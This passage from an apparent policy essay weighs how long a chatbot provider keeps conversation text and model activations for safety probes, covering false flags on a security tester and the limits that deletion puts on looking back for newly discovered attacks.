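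A security tester who asks the chatbot to analyse malware might be flagged on Monday and cleared on Wednesday. The provider would delete the flag and the review copy a week later, but the original text would stay in the tester's account until its own 30-day limit. The provider could also ask the tester to donate the conversation as an example of a false alarm. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the provider should also compare the daily totals with what it expected and look for groups whose harmless work the probe flags too often.

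The 14-day limit on training activations gives engineers time to repeat a failed run. They will sometimes have to recompute deleted activations, which costs money, but the provider could justify a permanent archive only if it showed that the extra cost was unreasonable.

The plan also limits safety monitoring. If the team discovers a new kind of attack in June and suspects that it began in March, it can run a new probe on the past 30 days of text but can't check earlier conversations. For customers with zero data retention, it may not be able to look back at all. The provider could partly make up for this by letting a named manager order that specific conversations be kept for a specific investigation, with an end date, but this wouldn't bring back the conversations from March. A team that had kept every activation could have searched them, but it would also have held recoverable conversations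 from everyone else who used the chatbot that spring.
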